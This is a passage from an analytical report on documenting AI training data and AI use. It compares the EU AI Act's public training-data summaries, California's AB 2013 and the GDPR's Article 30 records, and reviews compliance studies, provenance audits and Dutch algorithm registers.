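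A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same kind that the provider used. The summary covers public datasets in more detail than private ones because their contents are not secret. The Commission requires little information on licensed data because rightsholders who sold a licence already know about it. But a journalist whose publisher licensed the newspaper's archive would not find the newspaper's name in the summary.

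The most specific requirement concerns websites. A provider that scraped the web, or had someone else do it, must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. If a large company scraped 200,000 domains, it would list 20,000, while a start-up would list 1,000. A start-up that scraped 12,000 domains would list 600. The rule caused confusion about its scope, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

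The list has gaps even when a provider follows the rule exactly. It names whole sites such as example.com, so an author who publishes on a large blogging platform would see only the platform's domain. A novelist's small website would probably fall outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain. A provider that downloads web text from Common Crawl reports it as a public dataset and does not have to list the domains in it.

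The summary does not have to list individual works, and the AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work. It also does not have to cover documents that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

The provider must publish the summary on its website, and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the day the model enters the EU market. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The form has a field for links to earlier versions. If a company modifies someone else's model enough to become a provider itself, it describes only the data it added and names the original model.

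The last part of the form draws on a separate duty in Article 53(1)(c), which requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law allows them to copy and analyse works unless the rightsholder has refused in a machine-readable way. The usual way is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the law is unsettled on which other methods count. A provider could therefore describe its policy accurately and still disagree with a publisher about whether it respected the publisher's wishes.

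### Dates and first enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A model that enters the EU market after that date needs a training-data summary immediately. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and they may omit information that they cannot reconstruct without disproportionate effort, as long as they state and justify the gaps. This concession is sensible for models trained before the template was published, though it favours developers that kept poor records.

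The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict access to the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August. The Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on a model, and tips from whistleblowers. Mätzler's firm, which represents providers in the EU, had found the Office's approach very cooperative until then.

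In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and had contacted developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding.

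Much of the public discussion of enforcement has since been about safety incidents. In September a Commission spokesman mentioned the possibility of recalling models, but he was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about such incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also covers an open letter from three civil society groups asking EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and other measures. The letter suggests that the Commission had not yet done much more than ask questions.

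### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, signed in September 2024 and in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data on their websites. It covers any generative system or service, free or paid, that is publicly available to Californians and has been released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system also counts as a developer. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

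Small firms are not exempt. Two people who fine-tune an open model and offer it to the public as a recipe chatbot have the same duty as OpenAI. The EU would probably require nothing from them, since fine-tuning rarely takes enough computing power to make someone a provider of a general-purpose model.

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics are:

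- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
- the number of data points, which may be a general range;
- the types of data points;
- whether the datasets contain material protected by copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they contain personal information;
- whether they contain aggregate information about consumers;
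- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why;
- when the data were collected, and whether collection continues;
- when the developer first used the datasets;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Several of these questions are more direct than the EU's. A Californian summary must state whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, while the EU template mentions these mainly as examples of what a provider might write about particular datasets. But California has no official form, no definition of a large dataset and no rule on listing websites, so developers can decide how general a "high-level" summary may be. The law also specifies no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

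xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the company argued that the law forces it to speak, takes its property without compensation and is too vague, each in breach of the US Constitution. The complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. In January xAI asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued.

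Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* explains that the judge decided only on emergency relief and left open whether the law is constitutional. AI Law Wiki therefore goes too far in calling this the first federal ruling to uphold a state law on AI transparency.

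xAI appealed to the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, and told it in May that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. On 22 July several outside groups filed briefs in support of California. One, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems and that such laws can break their hold. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case by an advocacy group, expected a ruling before the end of the year. In the meantime developers have to comply.

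China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to explain the source, scale and type of their training data when an authority inspects them. This resembles the access regulators have under Article 30, but the measures don't list what a written record must contain. In the EU, Germany and ten other countries called for new copyright rules for AI in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026), but the rules are still only a request.

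### Who has published a summary?

Hardly any large developer published a summary using the EU template in the first months after the duty began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* shows that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the start date and Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, both with only very brief descriptions of the training data. Mistral included a section on data in its technical documentation, but it was far less detailed than the template requires.

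*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the first systematic study of these summaries. Pandit also worked on the comparison of regulators' templates for Article 30. In January 2026 the researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. A wider search found four, all from smaller developers. It also found a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template, but Microsoft did not present it as the legally required summary.

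The researchers broke the template down into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives a contact address. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted it by importance and combined the results into two percentages. The transparency percentage measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness percentage measures whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it.

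| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash (Poland) | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft gave a poor answer to the form's question about whether the developer used public datasets. It wrote that it follows all laws on personal information. The other results show that a small organisation can fill in the form well, which weakens any claim that such a duty is beyond small developers.

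However, the researchers counted optional fields as compulsory, so a summary could lose points without breaking the law. One person scored the summaries and another checked the scores, which is less reliable than two people scoring independently. The scores also measure how well a developer filled in the form, and the form requires very little from some developers. Bria AI, for example, trained only on licensed data, so it could score highly without naming any suppliers.

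By mid-2026 some large developers had started to publish summaries of their training data. Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but still none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. More followed around the start of enforcement. Pandit and Blankvoort's group in Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, had found 39 by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026), and its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 by early December.

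The timing suggests that the threat of fines prompted some developers to publish summaries. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* had suggested in March that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. Among Chinese developers, the lab could find a summary only from MiniMax in August, but by December its list also included ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Enforcement may not explain the whole increase, because developers also released new models in those months and the researchers had more time to search.

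The list also names 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab found none. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. This part of the analysis is preliminary, and some gaps may be lawful. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. That might be acceptable if Sol is a version of Luna trained on much the same data, but the lab could not tell whether it is. The lab also had trouble finding some of the published summaries, because there is no central register and OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page.

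### How specific are the summaries?

The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December. For transparency, 15 received a B or better, 46 a C or C+, and three a D or D+. Usefulness grades were lower, with 27 summaries at D+ or below. Small, mostly open projects such as Pleias and OpenLLM France lead the list. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness, while those from Google, Mistral and xAI received a C.

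Most summaries thus contain some information, but little that a rightsholder could use. When the lab reviewed the first 39 in August, no provider had listed the websites it scraped, although this is the template's most specific requirement. Most named Common Crawl but not which of its dated editions they had used, which a publisher would need to know to look up its own pages. Mistral did not give the name of its crawler, which a website owner needs in order to block it.

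The wording was also often vague. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it used the method for that model. Google published one document for a whole family of models, even though the lab thought their training differed significantly. xAI did not mention any measures against child sexual abuse material in its summary's field for illegal content.

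The first disclosures in California were no better. OpenAI and Anthropic published broad descriptions that stayed close to the law's wording and gave no details of individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The lack of a template to compare them against also makes it harder to argue that anything is missing.

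The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates large developers on a hundred points that include training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies revealed least. Changes in the questions and the companies covered may explain part of the fall. IBM came first with 95 points, yet four of its Granite models are on the Dublin lab's list of missing summaries, so a company can apparently be open about its models overall without publishing the summaries that the law requires.

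Better compliance might not be enough, either. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) compare these laws to nutrition labels and argue that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Still, publishing the summaries has made it possible to measure compliance. Three researchers were able to grade the first ones without needing anyone's permission. After eight years, there is no comparable study of Article 30 records, because outsiders cannot read them.

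### The three duties compared

The table compares the record of processing with the two public summaries. The AI Act's confidential file for regulators has an audience closer to that of the Article 30 record, but there is no public evidence yet on how well providers keep it.

| | Article 30 record | EU training-data summary | California's AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Processing activity | General-purpose model, or several with identical summaries | Generative AI system or service |
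| Source of the data | Not required | Names of large public datasets and the most important scraped domains; little on private sources | Sources or owners of the datasets, in a high-level summary |
| Audience | Data protection authority, on request | Anyone | Anyone |
| Size rule | Exemption below 250 employees that few firms can use; below 1,000 once the reform is in force, except mainly for high-risk processing | No exemption by headcount, but a shorter list of domains for small and medium-sized firms; models trained with little computing power generally fall outside | None |
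| Maximum sanction | €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | None specified; probably penalties under the law on unfair competition |

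## Why is training data harder to record than ordinary processing?

The case for extending Article 30 to training data begins with a simple comparison. If a shop with 12 employees can describe its payroll in seven fields, a company that can afford to train a language model should be able to describe the data it used. But payroll is easy to describe because of six features that training data may lack:

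- It divides into a manageable number of units.
- Whoever writes the record knows where the data came from.
- The data change little between updates of the record.
- The firm can state the purpose in advance.
- The firm can erase the data at a stated time.
- Broad categories tell readers what they need to know.

### How many units does the record need?

A single entry for all the training, like the Lyon company's, would leave most of an inspector's questions unanswered. A more useful record would divide the data into smaller units, and for web text the obvious unit is the website.

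Web training data comes from too many websites to describe one by one. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 billion tokens of text from Common Crawl and found 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) counted 15.9 million domains in C4, a cleaned collection of English web text, and 45.2 million in Dolma, a newer collection.

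Wettig and colleagues considered domains "too granular" and sorted the pages by content instead. They defined 24 topics, such as health or religion, and 24 formats, such as news articles or product pages. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller model trained on those labels classified the rest. On pages that the large model labelled confidently, the small one chose the same topic 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. Developers can also repeat such a count as they work. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for selecting web text, tracks the mix of topics through every stage of filtering.

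A developer could therefore describe any web dataset in 48 percentages, which is no longer than many firms' records of processing. But the number of units is manageable only if the record omits where the data came from. A page about health could come from a hospital or from someone selling miracle cures, and a newspaper could not tell from the percentages whether the developer had used its articles.

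### Who knows where the data came from?

The lamp shop got its employees' bank details directly from the employees, but a developer often gets its training data through intermediaries, and the documentation tends to get worse along the way.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which contained 1,858 datasets. The researchers searched each dataset's web pages and research paper for its original source, its creators and its licence, which sets out what others may do with the data. Legal experts helped them classify the findings.

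More than 70% of the datasets had no specified licence on the websites where developers usually find them. Of the licences the researchers checked on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, 66% were in the wrong category of permitted use, often one more permissive than the creator had intended. The audit also gives some support to the other side, because the researchers reduced the share of unspecified licences from 72% to 30% using information that, in many cases, existed but nobody had passed on.

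A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. It focused on permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse as long as the user keeps the licence text and copyright notice. Only 3.5% of the datasets labelled with such a licence included its full text. Even among models trained on datasets with all the necessary documents, only 28% kept the copyright notice.

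*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, traced 232,270 chains and found that 62% included at least one item with no declared licence. Licences with real restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use, reached the final application in fewer than 7% of cases. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, and the study could not cover the rest. It is unclear whether developers who don't disclose their datasets follow licences better or worse than those who do.

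The same study describes Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. It circulated under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the material, although no rightsholder had agreed to this. Developers trained several well-known models on it, including Meta's LLaMA and Anthropic's Claude. A developer that copied the licence from the label into its records would have had a complete entry that wrongly showed permission to use the books. Such a mistake can be expensive, since a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

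When a model has a definite licence but one of its datasets has none, the dataset is usually one of a small number of very popular ones. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for about 90% of these cases, so properly documenting a few hundred datasets would fill many of the gaps in licensing records.

### How copying and filtering break the chain

Developers can lose licences through carelessness, but some ordinary steps in preparing data remove information even when they are careful. The simplest is removing duplicates. Suppose a novelist publishes a short story on her website and three other sites copy it. A developer that keeps only one version may keep one of the three copies, and its record will then name a site that had no right to the story. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of text from German academic websites, each text counts only towards the site whose copy the researchers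 kept. This is a sensible way to count, but the text may have originated on another site.

Filtering creates another gap, between the pages a developer collected and the pages it used. Before training, software has to separate the text of a web page from its menus and advertisements. According to The Decoder's *current language model training leaves large parts of the internet*, researchers applied three such programs to the same pages and then used identical filters. Of the pages that survived filtering, only 39% did so with more than one program. A list of websites is therefore a poor guide to what the model learned from, unless the developer makes the list after filtering.

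Developers may not know what text remains in a filtered dataset until someone measures it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of C4, unexpectedly found that the website with the most text was Google's patent database. Someone filling in a record from memory would probably have listed news, blogs and encyclopedias.

### Data written by other models

Synthetic data is data generated by a model. A developer might ask a strong model to write 100,000 arithmetic problems with solutions and then train a smaller model on them. This is often called distillation, because the smaller model learns to reproduce some of what the stronger one can do.

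Suppose the company in Lyon does this with an American model. It can easily document its own part of the history by recording the model's name, the date and the instructions it used. But the American model learned to solve such problems from data the company has never seen. If that model's developer published a vague training-data summary, or none, the company can't trace the data any further. The EU's template requires the model's name, so readers at least know where to look next. Even giving the name can cause problems. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 omitted the field for generating models already on the market and put the information in the next field.

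Several such steps can follow one another. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, started with 83 popular datasets for the later stages of training and worked backwards. AI agents read each dataset's documentation to identify the datasets it was built from, then did the same for those. People checked the doubtful cases. This produced a network of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Nobody had documented most of these links in one place. Some links came from merging datasets, and others from having a model rewrite old questions or answer them again.

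The creators of these datasets sometimes did not know what data they had inherited. In one dataset, 46% of the examples were redundant because it included both an older dataset and a larger one that already contained it. Another contained 38% of the problems from the mathematics test Omni-Math, although its creators had not added the test themselves. A model trained on this dataset could score highly on the test by remembering the answers. The creators had good reason to avoid this, so concealment is an unlikely explanation. The method is also limited because agents that read documentation cannot find a source that nobody mentioned.

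Developers also train on other models' outputs without meaning to. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 12% on the most prominent domains and 28% on the most obscure. Programs that detect such text make mistakes. The study corrected for them statistically, which works for an overall percentage but not for a single page. A developer could therefore honestly record that about a quarter of its web pages contain AI text without being able to say which pages do, or which models wrote the text.

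### What a developer could log

The best reply to these difficulties is that developers already process their data with software that can record what it does. A payroll clerk has to write a description of payroll, whereas a program that downloads a web page can save the address and date with the text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions MLflow2PROV, which extracts a dataset's history from common machine-learning software with little extra work for the developer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists other tools, including DVC, which tracks versions of a dataset.

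Scale does not seem to be the obstacle. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection with more than a trillion tokens of public-domain text. Each document has an identifier, a licence and a creator, and a title and date where these are known. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (2025) provides domain statistics for 96 editions of Common Crawl and lists of web addresses for three large training datasets. Two university researchers compiled these from outside, so a large developer can do the same for its own data.

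However, many developers have thrown the information away. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined ten large datasets and found web addresses in only five. Restoring the history later takes far more work than saving it. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026), which traced the origins of datasets used to train models to reason, calls the work labour-intensive and found that later datasets had reused material without attribution. This is a good argument for imposing the duty before developers collect their data, rather than when the model goes on sale, which would be too late.

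A log also records only where the developer obtained a file, and better software cannot change that. For Books3, the recorded source would have been a download page with a misleading label. Under the GDPR, an inspector can then check the processor's record, but a student who uploads a dataset does not have to provide a training-data summary. A common format would help those who want to pass on a dataset's history, and the standards organisation OASIS has a committee working on one, with Microsoft and Red Hat among its members. But a format would not remove the risk of copyright lawsuits, which, as Mahari and colleagues point out, discourages developers from naming their sources.

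### Do the data stay the same?

A developer trains a model on a fixed copy of web data. The live web changes constantly, and Common Crawl grows by 3 to 5 billion pages every month according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but the copy never changes once training is over. In one respect, this makes a training dataset easier to record than payroll, which changes as people join, leave and fall ill. The developer needs a new entry when it trains again, but the old entry remains correct for the old model.

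The permissions attached to training data change over time. Longpre and colleagues used an internet archive to reconstruct the monthly crawler instructions of about 14,000 websites from 2016 to 2024. Of the text that three training datasets took from their largest websites, less than 3% came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI developer or web archive in April 2023. A year later, the share was between 20% and 33%. A record that says "public websites that allowed crawling" could therefore be true on the day of collection and look false a year later. The developer can solve this by recording the collection date and saving each site's instructions along with its pages.

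Sources can also disappear. The Pile, a collection that many developers used, is no longer online, and its successor contains only public domain or openly licensed text. A record that names The Pile is still accurate, but an inspector can no longer download the original to check its contents. Changing or disappearing sources are less of a problem if the record refers to a particular version and somebody keeps a copy.

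### Can the developer state the purpose?

The purpose of a general-purpose model is hard to specify, and its training data was usually created for a different purpose. The lamp shop collects bank details to pay people, but most web pages were written to inform customers, entertain readers or sell things, not to train models.

The original purpose is worth recording because it affects the quality of the data. Researchers use RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, to test document-sorting software, but it began as evidence for lawsuits. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) traces the collection's defects to this origin. Many of the category labels' mistakes arose because non-specialists added the labels afterwards, and the pages still carry identification codes that lawyers stamp on evidence. An entry that gave the purpose as "testing document software" would have left out the origin that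 explains these defects.

Developers still have reasons for choosing particular data, even if they cannot list every use of the model. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of web pages to find which mixture did best on two tests. The best mixture for a test of academic knowledge contained many more pages on science and technology, while the best for a test of everyday common sense contained more tutorials and more pages about homes and hobbies. A developer that adjusts its data this way could write "extra science pages, to improve answers to academic questions" next to the relevant part of the dataset.

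Such an entry would explain the developer's choices better than "training a language model" does, but it would not help predict what customers will do with the finished model. Predicting that requires records of how the model is used.

### What does erasure achieve?

The shop can delete an old payslip completely, but a model keeps whatever it learned from a book even after the developer deletes the book. Mahari and colleagues describe training as "largely irreversible". For example, a Danish organisation of rightsholders forced the withdrawal of the Books3 dataset in 2023, but developers had already trained models on it, and the withdrawal did not change those models. If other developers then trained on the models' outputs, some influence of the books may have passed to companies that never had a copy.

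A record that gives only the date on which the developer deleted its files might be misleading under the GDPR. Deleting the copied pages may not be enough, because the model itself may count as personal data. The same record would be adequate under a copyright ruling in a case brought by the photo agency Getty, where the court held that a model's internal numbers are not an infringing copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* raises the question of what developers would have to change if a higher court reversed that ruling.

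Two dates would mostly solve this, one for deleting the copied data and one for withdrawing the model. Article 30's "where possible" would let a developer say that it has not decided when to retire its model. The trade-off between erasure and evidence is harder, because nobody can compare the record with data that have been deleted. The developer could keep the list of addresses, with a digital fingerprint of each text (a short code that changes if the text does). Anyone with the original text could then check whether it was in the dataset, although even a small edit would prevent a match.

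### Are broad categories enough?

Supporters of the precedent can also argue that the previous objections set too high a standard. Article 30 requires only categories of data, which a developer can supply. An entry such as "public web pages, licensed newspapers, 5% synthetic data" is at least as informative as "customers: names and addresses".

People can follow up on a vague record of ordinary processing. A customer can ask a shop whether it has her address, and the shop can search its orders. An inspector can demand more detail. The owner of a website, however, often does not know which AI developers to ask. The EU requires large providers to name the largest 10% of the domains they scraped, but even that is not enough for most owners.

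Suppose a large developer scrapes 10 million domains itself and keeps an average of 10,000 tokens from each, or 100 billion in total. Suppose also that domain sizes vary as much as they do in C4. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that the median domain in C4 has 964 tokens and the 99th-percentile domain has 137,117. The study does not give the share of tokens held by the largest 10% of domains, but a log-normal curve fitted to these figures, a standard model for very unequal sizes, puts it at about 80%.

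| | Listed domains | Unlisted domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 1 million | 9 million |
| Share of the text | 80% | 20% |
| Tokens in total | 80 billion | 20 billion |
| Average tokens per domain | 80,000 | About 2,200 |

The list covers most of the text but leaves out most of the owners, because a few large sites hold most of the text. The 80% figure is a rough estimate, and small sites may account for more of other datasets. Visokay and colleagues found that the 90% of domains with the fewest important links to them hold about two-fifths of all pages. A small company has to list only 1,000 domains, so it would leave out 9,999,000 owners. On the same curve, its list would cover only about 5% of the text, though the curve is least reliable for the very largest sites.

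A site's absence from the list barely lowers the chance that it was included in the training data. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that Common Crawl's editions of July to September 2026 contained 13.4% of all registered German domains. If a developer used every domain in those editions and listed one in ten of them, the chance that a German owner's domain was included would be 13.4% before the owner checked the list and 12.2% after the owner found it missing. The chance is higher for an owner with a working website, because many registered domains have none.

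A complete, searchable list would let each owner check whether their site was included. The Washington Post built such a tool for C4, and Willison reports in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart* that he found simonwillison.net in 106,649th place, with 0.0001% of the text. That rank is within the top 1% of C4's domains, so his blog would have appeared on the EU's shorter list too. The lamp shop's website probably would not, and its owner would need the full list. At about 20 characters per name, a list of 10 million domains takes up some 200 megabytes, less than many films. File size is therefore not a reason to keep the list secret, though developers have other reasons.

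## Can the uses of an AI system be recorded in the same way?

A developer can document how it made a model but rarely knows what each customer does with it. The AI Act therefore gives deployers their own duties. A deployer may have to keep logs, inform people and, in some cases, assess the effects on their rights. But the Act does not require an ordinary company to list what it uses AI for, and that list would be the closest equivalent to a record of processing.

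### The AI Act's duties once a system is in use

Nearly all of these duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, such as the program that ranks the furniture shop's job applicants. Article 12 requires the provider to build such a system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help the provider and the deployer notice risks and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies minimum contents for the logs only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. These systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

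The provider (under Article 19) and the deployer (under Article 26(6)) must keep the logs for at least six months. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control, as the European Commission's *Article 26* states for deployers. If the shop uses the ranking program through a browser, the logs are probably on the vendor's servers, and the shop may have nothing to keep. Firms that do have logs may struggle to use them. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

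Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and report serious incidents. An employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them. The shop would have to tell applicants that a program helps choose between them. None of these duties requires a written inventory. The closest is a rule that police forces using AI to identify people in recorded footage must document each use in the case file and report to the authorities every year.

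Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to write a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, the kinds of people it will affect, the risks to them, the human oversight, and what happens if something goes wrong. The descriptions of the process and the people affected resemble an Article 30 entry under the GDPR, but Article 30 does not require the duration or frequency of use. The deployer must also send the results to an authority without waiting for a request. The duty covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

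Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act provide for an EU database of high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Providers must register their systems before selling them. Public authorities must register their use of these systems, and may not use one that its provider has not registered. Anyone will be able to search most of the database, but entries on policing and migration go into a closed section. Private deployers do not register, so a job applicant could find a program that ranks applicants, and its vendor, but not the private employers that use it.

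### What the 2026 amendments changed

Almost none of this applies yet. The European Parliament approved amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved them on 29 June, and they took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The amendments postponed the duties on logs, deployers and fundamental-rights assessments, as they did those on the provider's documentation, to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The postponement does not explicitly cover registration, but the rules that define a high-risk system start on the same dates, so in practice registration has to wait too.

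Some systems will be exempt for longer. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the amendments, a system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design changes significantly after that. The exception also covers later copies of the same product. In 2029 the shop could therefore buy a ranking program that first went on sale in 2026, and neither the shop nor the vendor would have to keep logs unless the vendor had significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

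The amendments also shortened one registration form. The form is for systems that belong to a sensitive field but, in the provider's view, pose no significant risk, for example because they only put applications into a standard layout. The Commission had proposed to end registration for these systems. Parliament and the Council kept it but removed two items from the form, the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where it offers the system. The provider must still write down its reasons, and national authorities can ask to see them. The reasons have thus moved from a public register to an internal document, much as the contents of notifications did when Article 30 replaced the 1995 system.

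Another amendment, the new Article 4a, relies on the record of processing itself. It lets providers and deployers use sensitive data to find and correct bias in an AI system if strictly necessary. If the shop wants to check whether its program ranks disabled applicants lower, it must explain in its record of processing why it needs data on disability and why other data would not be enough. The earlier version of this rule applied only to providers of high-risk systems. EU lawmakers have thus already extended the Article 30 record for AI, though only for one unusual purpose.

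### How public registers of algorithms have fared

Some governments already publish lists of the algorithms they use. The Dutch register, launched in 2022, also covers algorithms that are not AI, such as a program that applies fixed rules to decide who gets a benefit. According to the ministry's letters and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), the register grew from 675 entries in January 2025 to 1,450 on 5 June 2026, by which time 513 organisations had joined.

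The number of entries varies widely between municipalities. Amsterdam has 69, while Maastricht and Dordrecht have none. Asten, a small municipality near Eindhoven, has 13, and Eindhoven has six. Asten is unlikely to use twice as many algorithms as a city many times its size, so the number of entries probably depends more on how diligently officials fill in the register than on how much they automate.

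The best test of completeness comes from the Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), it asked 70 central government organisations to list their AI systems, and all of them replied. They reported 433 systems, of which only 22, or 5%, were in the register. That figure overstates the gap, because the 433 included 141 systems that the organisations had stopped using and 167 experiments, and not every system had to be in the register. But even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in use, the register would have covered only 18% of those.

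The auditors did not check the answers, and the true total may be higher. Some organisations were unsure whether they were using systems that the AI Act prohibits. The auditors also noted that organisations have an incentive not to classify a system as high-risk, because they then avoid the strict requirements. This incentive would most affect a register limited to high-risk systems, since any high-risk system classified otherwise would be missing from it.

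Registration is still not a legal duty in the Netherlands. Central government bodies agreed to register all their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). In a September 2025 letter to parliament, the interior ministry rejected a legal duty for the time being (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). It preferred to develop standards that auditors could check, and it asked the government's audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the entries.

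Some gaps in records of AI use are unintentional. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) discusses research on software that selects applications or files for closer inspection. The researchers thought public bodies might not recognise all such tools, because it is often unclear when sorting files becomes risk selection. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, adds that smaller organisations often lag behind because they lack the staff to manage the technology they use.

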